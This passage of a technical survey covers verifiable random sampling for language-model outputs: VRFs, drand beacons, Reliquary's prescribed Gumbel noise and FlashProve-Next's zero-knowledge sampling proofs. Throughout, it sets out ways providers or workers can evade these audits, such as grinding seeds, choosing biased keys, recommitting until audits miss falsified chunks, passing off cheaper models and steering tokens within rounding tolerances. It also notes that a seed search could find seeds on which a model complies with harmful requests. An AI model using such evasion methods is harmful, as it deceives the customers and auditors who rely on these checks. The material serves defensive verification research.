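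A verifiable random function (VRF) replaces the list of committed secrets with one secret key. For any input, the key gives a single random-looking output and a proof, which anyone can check with the matching public key. In a common design based on BLS signatures, the owner of the secret key $s$ computes the proof $\pi$ and the output $y$ for an input $x$ as

$$\pi = H_1(x)^s, \qquad y = H_2(\pi),$$

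where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are hash functions. The public key is $g^s$ for a publicly known $g$. An operation called a pairing lets anyone confirm that the proof and the public key contain the same $s$, without revealing it.

IETF's *VRF* (2022), a draft from the internet standards body, defines uniqueness, the property that prevents grinding. For a fixed public key and input, nobody can feasibly find valid proofs for two different outputs. However, a provider that controls any part of the input, such as a timestamp, can try many inputs. Gorman and colleagues describe how Chainlink, a widely used randomness service, limits this. A public program gives every request a unique number, and the server adds the hash of the ledger block that contains the request. That hash did not exist when the customer sent the request, so the server could not have computed the output beforehand.

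The last source is a public randomness beacon, which publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand's quicknet, which publishes a value every three seconds. A minimum number of independent operators must sign each round together, and a hash of their joint signature is the random value. A smaller group cannot predict the value, and the operators can't pick among several values because each round has only one valid signature. If the request is fixed before a given round and the seed comes from that round, neither side can aim for a particular seed.

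A program that uses a beacon must handle missing values carefully. Gorman and colleagues show that if the program uses the next value when the current one is unavailable, a user can wait until an unwelcome value has expired and then draw again.

| Source of the seed | Who can grind alone | Who can know the seed before the request is final | If provider and customer collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's choice | The customer | The customer | They can use any seed |
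| Committed secret and customer's nonce | Nobody | Nobody | They can search for a nonce |
| VRF of the request | The provider, if it controls part of the input | The provider, if it can guess the input | They can search for an input |
| Later beacon value | Nobody, if each request has one record | Nobody | They cannot search in advance |

The provider can refuse to answer in all four cases. The last column matters for the prediction market, where a trader could bribe the operator, and is the main reason to accept a beacon's delay.

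### A key that biases its own output

A provider that generates its own VRF key may be able to choose one that biases the outputs. *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions* (Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues) examines 20 constructions whose security proofs do not assume a perfectly random hash function. None fully protects against maliciously chosen keys, and 13 fail even the weakest of the paper's three standards.

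One of the attacks is easy to follow in a simplified scheme. The key consists of numbers $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n$, the input is a string of bits $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the output is determined by the product

$$a_0\, a_1^{x_1} a_2^{x_2} \cdots a_n^{x_n}.$$

An honest owner picks all the numbers at random. A dishonest one picks a single number $\alpha$ and sets $a_i = \alpha^i$, which turns the product into

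$$a_0\,\alpha^{\,x_1 + 2x_2 + \dots + n x_n}.$$

The output now depends only on the sum in the exponent. The inputs 110 and 001 both give a sum of 3, so they produce the same output. With 128-bit inputs there are only 8,257 possible sums, so the provider can compute every seed in advance and look for a key whose seeds suit it. For one published scheme, Carnemolla and colleagues give evidence that no efficient check could reject such keys without also rejecting nearly all honest ones.

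Hashing the result, as the BLS design does with $H_2$, destroys this structure. According to Carnemolla and colleagues, schemes that hash the result resist biased keys, provided the hash function behaves like a random one. But a provider could still generate thousands of keys properly and register the one that gives it the best answers to questions it expects. The seed should therefore also depend on something the provider cannot know when it registers the key, such as the customer's nonce.

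### Why the order matters

Lim and Yong measured how easily a provider can exploit random numbers that come from its own data. In their experiment, these numbers determine which parts of a computation a verifier audits, but using them to sample tokens has the same weakness.

Their system divides the model's computation into chunks, commits the provider to the values at the boundaries between them, and then proves a random selection of chunks. If the selection is just a hash of the provider's commitments, the provider can falsify a boundary value, see which chunks the hash selects, and alter the commitment until the selection misses the false chunks. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the provider did not need to run the model again. In the test, a false boundary value made two of 25 chunks wrong:

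| Chunks selected | Chance of catching the false value in one draw | Average attempts needed to escape | Most attempts in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 37% | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.00 | 16 |

Even the longest search in the table took only a fifth of a second, so a check that should catch the provider 65% of the time never caught it. When Lim and Yong instead fixed the commitments first and drew the selection with 2,000 different outside values, the false boundary went undetected in 34% of the draws with ten chunks, and a real provider would get only one draw.

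Once every computer that ran the model has posted a commitment, *VeriLLM* derives the audit positions from a hash of all the commitments. If the last computer to post can see the others' commitments, it can try different versions of its own commitment and calculate the audit positions each would produce. Setting the positions after all commitments are posted is therefore not enough if the commitments also supply the randomness.

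A seed for tokens has the same weakness if it is a hash of something the provider writes, such as its receipt. Even a beacon value published later doesn't help if the provider can register several versions beforehand and choose one afterwards. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a party that has to reveal a random tenth of a private dataset. With ten bad items among 1,000, a single draw misses them all 35% of the time. Someone who secretly registers five versions of the dataset and shows only the best draw avoids detection 88% of the time. They propose giving each audit a name in advance and allowing only one registration per name.

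### A protocol for one request

Karamuk and colleagues' design selects items from a dataset, but it adapts readily to a language model:

1. The customer writes a record that contains the prompt, the model, the decoding settings, the version of the sampling code, a random nonce and a unique request name. The record also states the current beacon round, $a$.
2. The customer signs the record and sends it to the provider. They send its hash, $h$, together with the name and the round, to one or more independent registration servers.
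3. The provider and the servers check that the name is unused and that round $a+2$ is still at least a second away. They then sign and date a receipt for $h$.
4. The beacon publishes the value $\rho$ for round $a+2$. Anyone who has $h$ can now compute the seed with HMAC, a standard keyed hash: $\text{seed} = \mathrm{HMAC}_{\rho}(h)$.
5. The provider derives the noise for every position from the seed, generates the answer, and signs it together with $h$.
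6. A verifier checks the signatures, the registration times and the beacon value, recomputes the seed, and repeats the draws by same-seed replay.

The provider can't change the nonce or the prompt without changing $h$, which it signed before the seed existed. The record also states the round, so a submission that arrives late can't move to another one. In Karamuk and colleagues' tests with three servers, all 807 accepted submissions used the prescribed round. An earlier rule that let each server pick the next round sometimes gave one submission two different draws. At least one of the required servers must be honest about names and times, because a dishonest server could help the provider backdate a record.

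With quicknet, the seed arrives three to six seconds after the customer signs. The provider can process the prompt in the meantime, since the first logits do not depend on the seed, but it cannot draw the first token until the seed arrives. That is a long wait in a chat. A customer who only wants protection from the provider can avoid the delay with a committed secret or a VRF.

### Failed requests

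As with EigenAI, a customer whose request fails should resend the same record, because a new seed would give the provider another draw. Gorman and colleagues give the simplest example, in which someone who requests a random bit twice and can keep either result gets the bit they want three times out of four. The provider should also store the finished answer and resend it, because rounding could change the text on a second run.

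The provider can still refuse to deliver the answer. In Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, the person relying on the result asks the servers directly what the other party registered, and a registered draw without a complete result counts as a failed audit. The drawback is that genuine faults also count as failures.

A public failure rate would limit how much a language-model provider could influence outcomes by refusing requests. To suppress an outcome with a 5% probability, the provider would have to fail 5% of the affected requests, which might pass as poor reliability. To return only that outcome, it would have to fail the other 95%.

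### What a customer learns from the seed

A customer who knows the seed before writing the request can adapt the wording to it. With an open-weight model, they can test prompts with that seed on their own computer until one gives the answer they want. Larsen's study of refusals suggests that such a search could also find seeds with which a model complies with a harmful request. The search is less useful with a closed model, because the customer has to send every attempt to the provider and could get a new draw just by asking again.

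Learning the seed afterwards is safer, but it still reveals something about the model. With Gumbel-max sampling, the chosen token $c$ had the highest total, so for every other token $v$ that the filters allowed,

$$z_v - z_c \le T\,(g_c - g_v).$$

In the example from the first section, the noise for A, B and C was 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, and B won at temperature 1. A customer who knows the noise can work out that A's logit exceeds B's by at most 1.4 and C's exceeds B's by at most 1.8. A single sampled token gives a limit like this for every other candidate in the vocabulary, and further draws tighten the limits. A company that hides log-probabilities to make its model harder to copy might therefore prefer to reveal seeds only to an auditor.

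### Reliquary's chain from a secret to a token

Reliquary is a network that trains a language model on text generated on strangers' computers, much as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that hosts many such networks, and its coordinator pays anyone whose text passes the checks.

Activation fingerprints were not enough to prevent cheating on an earlier Bittensor network. Templar Research's *grail-v0* reports two attacks from its early deployment that left the fingerprints valid. Workers could pass off a smaller model's text by prefill, the gap already known from TOPLOC, or alter the first few tokens to slip in the answer to the problem. Templar Research added a check on token probabilities, but it sometimes flagged honestly generated text, so a worker was banned only after failing it on a large share of the sampled texts.

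Reliquary instead prescribes the random draw. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, describe how the noise for each token follows from one secret:

1. For each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the coordinator draws a 32-byte secret and immediately publishes a commitment to it.
2. When a worker takes on a problem, the coordinator hashes the secret with the problem and the checkpoint number. The result is the nonce for that problem.
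3. A second hash combines the nonce with the number of the answer, since each problem gets 16 answers, and with the position of the token.
4. A fast mixing function combines that result with each token's number in the vocabulary. This gives a uniform number for every token, which the software converts into Gumbel noise.
5. The worker makes the Gumbel-max draw with this noise.
6. The coordinator reveals the secret once the checkpoint is more than 16 versions old. Anyone can then compare it with the commitment.

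The noise is bit-for-bit identical on three types of GPU and on a CPU. Using it slows a worker with 16-bit weights by 0.7% on an RTX 4090, a consumer card.

A worker in INTELLECT-2 could generate several answers and submit the one it preferred. In Reliquary, generating an answer again with the same checkpoint gives the same noise. Using a second account doesn't change the noise either, because the hash doesn't include the worker's identity.

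### The match rate and the pay

With the noise fixed, the correct token depends only on the logits. The coordinator recomputes the logits when it trains on the text and compares the token it would choose with the worker's. The match rate is the share of positions where the two agree, excluding positions where one token has a probability of 99% or more, because those would usually match even with the wrong noise.

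An answer is used for training only if its match rate is at least 0.90 and no token's total is more than 8 below the top total. For the end token, the limit is 1. INTELLECT-2 required the end token to have a probability above 0.1, but Fanucci and El Hassani found honest answers that ended on a token with a probability below one in a million. A rule based on the draw accepts such an ending if the noise selected it.

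Workers earn a fixed price for each matched token in an accepted answer. If 120 tokens in a 10,000-token answer do not match, the worker is paid for 9,880. This rule alone would not deter workers from using cheaper models. Without the minimum match rate, a worker running 4-bit weights on an RTX 3090 would earn 59% more per second than an honest one, because the extra speed would more than make up for the unpaid tokens.

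In laboratory tests, the match rate depended mostly on numerical precision:

| What the worker runs | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Final layer in 32 bits | 0.994 |
| Final layer in 16 bits | 0.986 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.985 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.963–0.970 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.854–0.856 |

Honest workers with five types of graphics card differed by at most 0.0006. The minimum of 0.90 excludes 4-bit weights. A single answer is usually enough to detect 8-bit weights too (AUC 0.98 to 0.997), but the coordinator deliberately accepts them and pays less. An 8-bit cache is almost indistinguishable from an honest setup (AUC 0.55). Even vLLM compared with itself on the same card reached only about 0.996, so perfect agreement is not achievable.

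### Replacing tokens during training

The coordinator can accept imperfect text because it corrects the mismatches. Training on text from a slightly different model normally pulls the trained model towards that other model. Fanucci and El Hassani's method, Gumbel substitution, uses the coordinator's own choice of token as the training target instead of the worker's.

Suppose the worker wrote "hence" where the coordinator's logits and the same noise give "thus". Training then adjusts the probability of "thus" at that point, while the worker's text, including "hence", stays as context for later tokens. Because "thus" is an exact draw from the trained model's own probabilities, the pull towards the worker's model cancels out on average. The coordinator does not need to know which hardware or precision the worker used.

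The cancellation is only approximate in the live system, partly because rejecting answers with many mismatches slightly skews those that remain. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model with badly mismatched text, training without correction collapsed at step 184, while training with substitution was still stable when the run stopped at step 323. With a realistic 8-bit worker and only 120 steps, substitution earned about 0.05 less reward than no correction, with both scoring around 0.8.

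### Why Gumbel-max gives steadier matches

Reliquary's developers first tried inverse-CDF sampling. It produced so many mismatches on instruction-following tasks that an early version of the checks rejected 55 of 64 honest groups of answers. With the same small differences between worker and coordinator, Gumbel-max disagreed 2.1 to 2.6 times less often:

| Worker's setup | Total variation distance | Mismatches, inverse-CDF | Mismatches, Gumbel-max |
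|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer in 16 bits | 1.2% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Final layer in 32 bits | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 3.2% | 8.1% | 3.9% |

The difference arises because inverse-CDF sampling relies on a running total of probabilities. Suppose ten tokens each have a probability of 10%, but the worker's arithmetic changes only the first, to 11%, and the last, to 9%. All nine boundaries between the tokens then move by one percentage point, so the worker and coordinator disagree 9% of the time. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and small errors on unlikely tokens early in the list can shift the boundaries of likely ones.

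With Gumbel-max, an error in one logit changes only that token's total. In the ten-token example, the two sides disagree about 1.8% of the time. In general, if $d$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, the rate of disagreement with Gumbel-max lies between

$$d \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2d}{1+d}.$$

No method can disagree less often than $d$, so Gumbel-max disagrees at most twice as often as necessary. This also makes cheating easier to detect. Under inverse-CDF sampling, a test on a single answer distinguished 8-bit weights from honest ones with an AUC of only 0.82 to 0.86.

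### The production run

From 22 October to 2 November 2026, Reliquary trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 worker accounts. The average match rate was 0.979, and the coordinator substituted 1.21% of the tokens. The model improved on all eight benchmarks, and its score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. These gains show that the system can train a model, but they can't be attributed to substitution because no comparison run was done without it.

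Almost no workers stated their precision, but their match rates on mathematics problems clustered near the laboratory values. Most were around 0.986, the value for a 16-bit final layer, and a few stayed near 0.967, which fits 8-bit weights. A cluster of RTX 5090 cards at about 0.955 remains unexplained. Early in the run, the checks stopped a broken or dishonest worker whose match rate fell as low as 0.58.

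The match rate fell from 0.990 in the first 20 steps to between 0.97 and 0.98 later, mainly on instruction-following and tool-use tasks. Fanucci and El Hassani have not found the cause. Such a decline makes thresholds harder to set, because the coordinator can't tell how much disagreement to expect from an honest worker.

A strict check can hurt honest workers when the software has a bug. An earlier version counted token positions incorrectly after vLLM paused a request to free memory, so workers used the noise for the wrong position. The bug affected 47.5% of honest answers on the RTX 3090 and fewer on cards with more room for the cache. After the fix, tests found no wrong positions among 44.9 million tokens.

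### What workers can still do

A worker can compute the noise for the whole answer from the nonce before it writes the first token, so it can choose an early token with the later draws in mind. Suppose the prescribed token at position 40 leads to a wrong solution, while the runner-up leads to a correct one. A worker that wants to influence the training can compute both continuations and submit the second, losing payment for only one token. To prevent this, the coordinator would have to reveal the noise one position at a time, after the worker had committed to the text so far. Workers could then no longer generate answers independently.

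The thresholds also leave room for changes. If an answer has 5,000 uncertain positions, the minimum match rate allows 500 mismatches, while an honest worker with the run's average rate would have about 105. The maximum gap of 8 is more than 40 times the largest gap in a test of honest answers from the current checkpoint. Fanucci and El Hassani set the limits this wide because workers may use checkpoints up to 16 versions old, whose answers differ more. When a gap exceeds 3, the coordinator replaces the suspicious tokens with its own and grades the answer again, but only after training the model on it. In the production run, 70 groups of answers influenced the model this way but earned no pay.

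Workers can't redraw a group of 16 answers, but they can look at it and choose not to submit it. They then lose the pay for the whole group, which discourages withholding but doesn't prevent it.

### From training to a service for customers

Reliquary's checks assume an honest coordinator. The coordinator could try many secrets before committing to one, but this would mostly interfere with its own training. A commercial provider in that position would have a motive to try many secrets, so in a service for customers, the noise would also have to depend on the customer's nonce or a beacon value published after the commitment.

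It would also have to include a request number. Reliquary's noise depends on the problem, the checkpoint and the position, so two customers who sent the same prompt would get the same noise, which carries the same risk as reusing a seed.

A match rate of 0.90 would be far too low to protect a customer who cares about a single word. Substitution, which can repair a training target, would come too late for a customer who has already read the sentence. A verifier would have to examine the gap at each token, as Token-DiFR does, or require exact reruns. The check would also add more work than it does in Reliquary, where the trainer has to compute the logits anyway. A customer's verifier would need the weights and a separate prefill pass.

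The training run used temperature 1 without top-k or top-p, but prescribed noise also works with other settings. For the final benchmarks, Reliquary's workers answered with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20. The verifier applied the same filters and rejected every answer that did not follow the prescribed noise, so workers could not submit the best of several attempts. Speculative decoding is a larger obstacle. Reliquary turns it off and requires a specific version of vLLM. A commercial provider that kept speculative decoding would need extra records for each token, such as those Karvonen and colleagues propose.

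## FlashProve-Next: a zero-knowledge proof of the sampling step

Token-DiFR, CommitLLM and Reliquary all require the verifier to have the model's weights. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, and often can't see the full prompt or the hidden reasoning. A zero-knowledge proof could give this customer similar assurance without revealing them. Song designed FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, to cover the random draw as well as the forward pass. Earlier proof systems cover much less of the draw.

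### What earlier proofs establish about the token

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of the model separately and links the proofs in a chain. The chain ends at the logits, so it doesn't cover how the provider turned them into a token.

Lim and Yong add a check that the delivered token has the highest logit. When they changed one token of a GPT-2 answer after completing the proof, the verifier rejected the answer at this check. But the check works only for greedy decoding, and a separate registry has to record which decoding policy the service promised. The check also applies to an integer version of the model, because integer arithmetic is easier to prove. For the small model TinyLlama, the highest logit went to different tokens in the integer and ordinary versions at about 15% of 334,705 test positions. A provider that honestly serves the ordinary version would therefore often be unable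 to prove its own answers.

Two older systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, also use integer arithmetic. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes such deployments as fixing the draws with a public, committed seed, if they sample randomly at all. The provider can still try many seeds and commit to the one it prefers. According to Song, FlashProve, a separate 2026 system with a similar name, also supports only greedy or fixed-seed decoding.

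*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as a function of the logits and a source of randomness. The provider commits to its logits when it answers. If an auditor picks the request, the provider proves that the tokens follow from those logits and that the logits are close to the true model's. However, the paper does not specify who supplies the random numbers, and a provider that supplies its own can justify any token the settings allow.

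### What the provider commits to

In FlashProve-Next, the provider publishes one value, the model ID, before it serves any requests. This value is a commitment to the weights, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule, the stop rule and a secret 256-bit sampling key, from which the sampler derives all its random numbers. A one-time zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed weights are well formed. Each request then works as follows:

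1. The customer and the provider each contribute a nonce.
2. The model answers on the provider's usual serving software, while added code records the inputs and outputs of each operation.
3. The provider commits to these records and to all the tokens, including any hidden reasoning.
4. A hash of the commitments and the visible answer selects some operations and some tokens at random.
5. The provider proves that each selected operation is correct to within rounding and that each selected token follows from the sampling rule.

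To check a token, the proof starts from the recorded output of the model's last layer, recomputes the logits with the committed weights, and repeats the draw with the committed key. The customer verifies the proof on an ordinary processor and never sees the logits or the key.

Every proof refers to the same model ID, so the provider can't change the key, the temperature or the hidden prompt for a single request. It can change them by publishing a new model ID, which everyone can see. But the commitment doesn't show that the hidden prompt is harmless. A provider that commits to a prompt favouring a sponsor can still produce valid proofs for the resulting answers. Gong and colleagues exploit the same limitation with model weights in an attack where the provider commits to a nominally large model whose weights make most of its computation unnecessary, and the proofs remain valid.

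### The sampling rule

Ordinary samplers take a lot of computation to prove. Top-p normally requires sorting the vocabulary, and Gumbel-max needs a random number for every token in it, which means 151,936 numbers for the Qwen3 models. Song therefore designed a new rule that gives practically the same probabilities with fewer operations.

**Integer weights.** The sampler finds the highest logit $m$ among the allowed tokens and measures how far below it each token's logit $z_v$ lies. It divides the distance by the temperature $T$, rounds it down to a multiple of 1/4,096, and looks up an integer weight in a fixed table:

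$$j_v = \left\lfloor \frac{4096\,(m - z_v)}{T} \right\rfloor, \qquad w_v = \mathrm{round}\!\left(2^{40} e^{-j_v/4096}\right).$$

The most likely token gets a weight of about 1.1 trillion. At temperature 1, tokens with logits more than about 28 below that token's logit get a weight of zero. All later steps use only integers, so two machines with the same token weights and random numbers always pick the same token.

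To apply top-p without sorting, the sampler finds the highest cut-off at which the tokens with weights at or above it hold at least a share $p$ of the total weight. At temperature 1, tokens A, B and C from the first section have scaled weights of 1,000, 368 and 135, which add up to 1,503. A top-p of 0.9 therefore requires at least 1,353. A alone has too little weight, but A and B together have 1,368, so the cut-off is 368 and C is dropped. The result can differ from ordinary top-p only if several tokens tie at the cut-off, because this rule keeps them all.

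The same test works for one token at a time. Token $v$ stays in if the tokens heavier than it hold less than the required share:

$$\sum_{u:\,w_u > w_v} w_u \;<\; p \sum_u w_u.$$

B stays because the only heavier token, A, has 66.5% of the total. C is removed because the tokens heavier than it have 91%.

The sampler divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 neighbouring tokens and adds up the surviving weights in each. It picks a bucket by Gumbel-max, using one noise value per bucket, and then picks a token within that bucket by inverse-CDF sampling, using a single random number.

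Suppose there are two buckets, with 60% and 40% of the weight. The logarithms of these shares are −0.51 and −0.92. If the noise is 0.1 for the first bucket and 0.8 for the second, the totals are −0.41 and −0.12, so the second bucket is selected. If the first token in that bucket holds three quarters of the bucket's weight, any random number below 0.75 selects it. The token's overall probability is 40% × 75% = 30%, the same as its share of the total weight.

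For the Qwen3 vocabulary this takes 4,748 noise values instead of 151,936. One call to the keyed random function supplies 16 of them, so a proof has to check only 298 calls per token. Across the 105 tokens in a standard proof, this takes less than one-fiftieth of the work of checking separate noise for every token.

Larger buckets would need even fewer noise values, but they make the draw more sensitive to small errors. Song simulated two models with slightly different logits and the same noise, and measured how often they picked the same token:

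| Bucket size | Small difference in logits (0.1) | Medium (0.3) | Large (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token (plain Gumbel-max) | 95% | 85% | 59% |
| 32 tokens | 87% | 74% | 48% |
| Whole vocabulary (plain inverse-CDF) | 55% | 30% | 21% |

These rates also affect the speed of speculative decoding. FlashProve-Next doesn't allow the standard acceptance rule, because that rule uses extra random numbers. Instead, the small model can draft tokens with the same noise as the large one. The server keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model would not have picked, and inserts the large model's choice there. The delivered text is the same as if the sampling rule had picked every token from the large model's logits, so the proof needs no record of which tokens the small model drafted. The match rate is lower with 32-token buckets, so the server accepts somewhat shorter drafts than with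 plain Gumbel-max. These simulations used artificial logits, and Song has not measured the rate with real models.

### Allowing for rounding

The logits in the proof can differ slightly from those the server used. The proof therefore includes a bound $R$ on the error in each logit, which it calculates from error limits the provider committed to for each type of operation. A public maximum stops the provider from committing to very loose limits.

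If both the highest logit and a given token's logit can be off by up to $R$, the difference between them can be off by up to $2R$. With $R = 0.1$ at temperature 1, the server's weight for a token can be up to 18% lower or 22% higher than the weight in the proof. In the scaled example, B's weight of 368 could have been anything from 301 to 449 on the server.

The proof gives each token a lowest and a highest possible weight, and works out which tokens are certain to pass the top-p filter and which might pass. With $R = 0.1$ and top-p 0.9, A and B are certain. C fails on the reference logits, but if A and B have their lowest weights and C its highest, A and B together hold only 87%, so C might pass. The proof then accepts a delivered token if three conditions hold:

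- The token might pass the top-p filter.
- Its bucket might have won. If $W_b^{\text{low}}$ and $W_b^{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest possible weights of bucket $b$, and $g_b$ is its noise, the token's bucket $c$ must satisfy

$$\log W_c^{\text{high}} + g_c \;\ge\; \max_b \left(\log W_b^{\text{low}} + g_b\right).$$

- The random number for the final choice might have landed on the token.

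A simpler design would apply the worst-case error to the whole vocabulary at once and look for two cut-offs, one for certain tokens and one for possible ones. Song shows that this fails in two ways. Sometimes no valid cut-off exists, so an honest provider can't complete its proof. For example, if the weights can be 18% too low or 22% too high, the lowest possible weights of all the tokens add up to less than 95% of the highest possible total. In other cases a cut-off exists, but the token at the cut-off no longer counts as certain.

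Losing that token can matter a great deal. A token with a probability of 99%, for example, fills a top-p of 0.95 by itself. Without it, no token is certain, so no bucket has a guaranteed weight to rule out the others. The one-token test avoids this because no other token can be heavier than the leader, which always counts as certain. In a test with 4,096 tokens, top-p 0.95 and logit errors of up to 0.1, the simpler bounds admitted 676 tokens per step on average, and Song's admitted 2.6.

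A zero-knowledge proof can't tolerate the few false alarms that Token-DiFR can, because an honest proof that fails from rounding reveals something about the hidden values in the model. At a failure rate of one in a million, a customer who sends a million requests has a good chance of seeing such a failure. Song proved that the sampling check always accepts an honest token, provided the server's errors stay within the declared limits.

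That condition depends on how the provider configures its software. PyTorch's default settings allow some long sums to use 16-bit intermediate results. On Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, three quarters of the affected rows then exceeded the limits, by a factor of up to 31, while the model processed the prompt. FlashProve-Next therefore requires 32-bit intermediate results.

### How much choice the rounding allowance leaves

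A provider that knows the key can see which tokens the check would accept at each step and choose the one it prefers. Song calls the width of this allowance the band, $\bar\delta$, which is about $2R/T$. If a token has probability $\pi$ and its bucket has probability $\pi_b$, the check accepts the token with probability at most about

$$(1 + 2\bar\delta)\,\pi + \bar\delta\,\pi_b.$$

With logits in a 16-bit format, the band is between 0.08 and 0.24 at temperature 1. With 32-bit logits it is about 0.0025, so Song requires providers to compute and sample from 32-bit logits. The table applies the formula to three cases:

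| Token's probability | Bucket's probability | Accepted at band 0.2 | Accepted at band 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2.4% | 1.02% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 1.0% | 0.013% |
| 1 in a million | 100% (one bucket for the whole vocabulary) | 20% | 0.25% |

In the first row, the wide band gives 1.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.024. The narrow band gives 1.005 × 0.01 + 0.0025 × 0.05, or about 0.0102, so the provider gains almost nothing. Song rejected plain inverse-CDF sampling because, with a single bucket and a wide band, the provider could deliver almost any allowed token at one step in five, as the last row shows.

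The middle row shows that buckets make a very rare token easier to reach when its neighbours in the vocabulary are likely, even if they are unrelated to it. With 32-bit logits, a one-in-a-million token in a 5% bucket becomes about 126 times easier to reach. If this held at every position of a 500-token answer, the provider could insert the token somewhere in up to 6% of answers, compared with 0.05% by chance.

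Checking more tokens doesn't help against this steering, because every token within the band counts as correct. A lower temperature makes the problem worse, since the band grows to about 0.01 at temperature 0.2. Song treats such steering as out of scope because it saves the provider no computation, but Song does require the provider to publish the band for each temperature. The figures come from small models, and Song has not measured the error bound for models with around 70 billion parameters.

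### Masks, stop rules and missing settings

FlashProve-Next checks allowed-token masks exactly, with no allowance for rounding. A public program turns the customer's required format into a state machine with at most 128 states, which tracks which tokens are allowed next. The proof checks every token of the answer against this machine, not only the tokens selected at random. The program also removes dead ends, so the model can always complete a valid answer.

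For the randomly selected tokens, the proof must also check the whole mask. A provider that wrongly forbade a rival's name would raise the probabilities of the remaining tokens, even if the delivered token was allowed. Comparing 151,936 entries one by one would take a lot of computation, so the proof turns each mask into a polynomial and compares the two polynomials at a random point.

For a vocabulary of four tokens with mask entries $a_1, \dots, a_4$, the polynomial is

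$$(1-r)(1-s)\,a_1 + (1-r)\,s\,a_2 + r(1-s)\,a_3 + r s\,a_4.$$

If two masks differ only in the last entry, their polynomials differ by $rs$, so the polynomials agree only if $r$ or $s$ is zero. This is very unlikely when both come from a very large range. For the full vocabulary, a wrong mask passes with probability below $2^{-186}$. The provider commits to the mask before it learns the random point, so it can't design a wrong mask to fit that point.

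Masking still distorts the probabilities, but the provider can no longer switch between plain masking and a corrected version without changing its committed rule.

The prototype proves that an answer ended with a proper end token or at its length limit. The design also covers customer-chosen stop strings, but the prototype rejects requests that contain them. Version 1 also rejects requests for log-probabilities or for the customer's own sampling settings. Instead, the provider fixes one temperature and one top-p value in the model ID. This is a small loss for customers of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, which already reject or ignore a requested temperature.

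FlashProve-Next also lacks top-k. Qwen3's default top-k is 20, so FlashProve-Next samples from a slightly different distribution than a standard Qwen3 service. Song expects to add top-k in a later version of the rule with the same one-token test.

### Why 105 checks, and what they can miss

A proof covers three groups: the computation on the prompt, the computation on the answer, and the generated tokens. By default, Song's guarantee applies when at least half of a group is wrong. That half is measured by the amount of computation for the first two groups and by the number of tokens for the third.

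If at least half of the tokens break the rule, a random check misses the problem at most half the time, and 105 checks all miss it with a probability of at most $2^{-105}$. The provider can try again, however. By changing the random padding in its commitments, it gets a new selection of tokens for the same answer. Song allows for $2^{64}$ such attempts over the lifetime of the service, which raises the total risk to

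$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}.$$

The target failure probability is $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. The 105 checks account for half of it, which leaves the other half for failures elsewhere in the proof system. Using 104 checks would take up the whole target.

For a threshold $\rho$ other than one half, each group needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{105 \ln 2}{-\ln(1-\rho)} \right\rceil$$

checks. Proving costs grow almost in proportion:

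| Share that must be wrong | Checks per group | Checks in total | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

A threshold of half is very loose for tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed Llama 3.1 8B with the wrong seed, 76% of the tokens still matched. An answer drawn with the wrong random numbers might therefore break the rule at only about a quarter of its positions. The default guarantee wouldn't cover such an answer, but one with a 20% threshold would.

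The checks work better in practice than the guarantee suggests. Song describes an answer with just under half of its tokens replaced as one that the system would still accept. But a proof fails if even one of the selected tokens breaks the rule, so the provider needs a selection that misses all the replaced tokens. For an answer of 500 tokens, the chances are:

| Tokens that break the rule | Chance that 105 checks miss them all | Average attempts needed |
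|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.0016% | 64,000 |
| 245 | about 2 in $10^{31}$ | about $5 \times 10^{30}$ |

A provider therefore cannot feasibly replace half of an answer or use the wrong random numbers throughout. Using the wrong numbers would take about three trillion attempts at a 76% match rate. The same calculation applies if the provider uses prefill to pass off a cheaper model's text, because each token that the real sampler would not have picked counts as a violation.

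A provider that forces a single brand name into an answer will almost always go undetected. Catching one bad token in 500 with the same certainty would take about 36,000 random checks, so proving every token would take less work.

Song also describes a mode that removes most of the retries. At the end of the answer, the provider sends a hash of its commitments to the customer or an auditor, who keeps it and then reveals an unpredictable seed that determines which items the proof checks. The previous section describes the same remedy for audit grinding. The mode uses 51 checks per group, or 153 in total, and aims for an error of at most about one in a million. A provider with only one draw of the checks would escape detection 90% of the time if it forced one token in 500, but only 0.5% of the time if it forced 50 of the 500. The seed only selects the checks, and the random numbers for the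 tokens still come from the provider's key and the two nonces.

### What the proofs cost

Song tested the system on two small models. The times in the table include preparing the proof but not generating the answer.

| Model | Checks | Graphics card | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 65 minutes | 150 MB | 12 seconds |
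| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | RTX 6000D | 9.5 minutes | 8 MB | 11 seconds |
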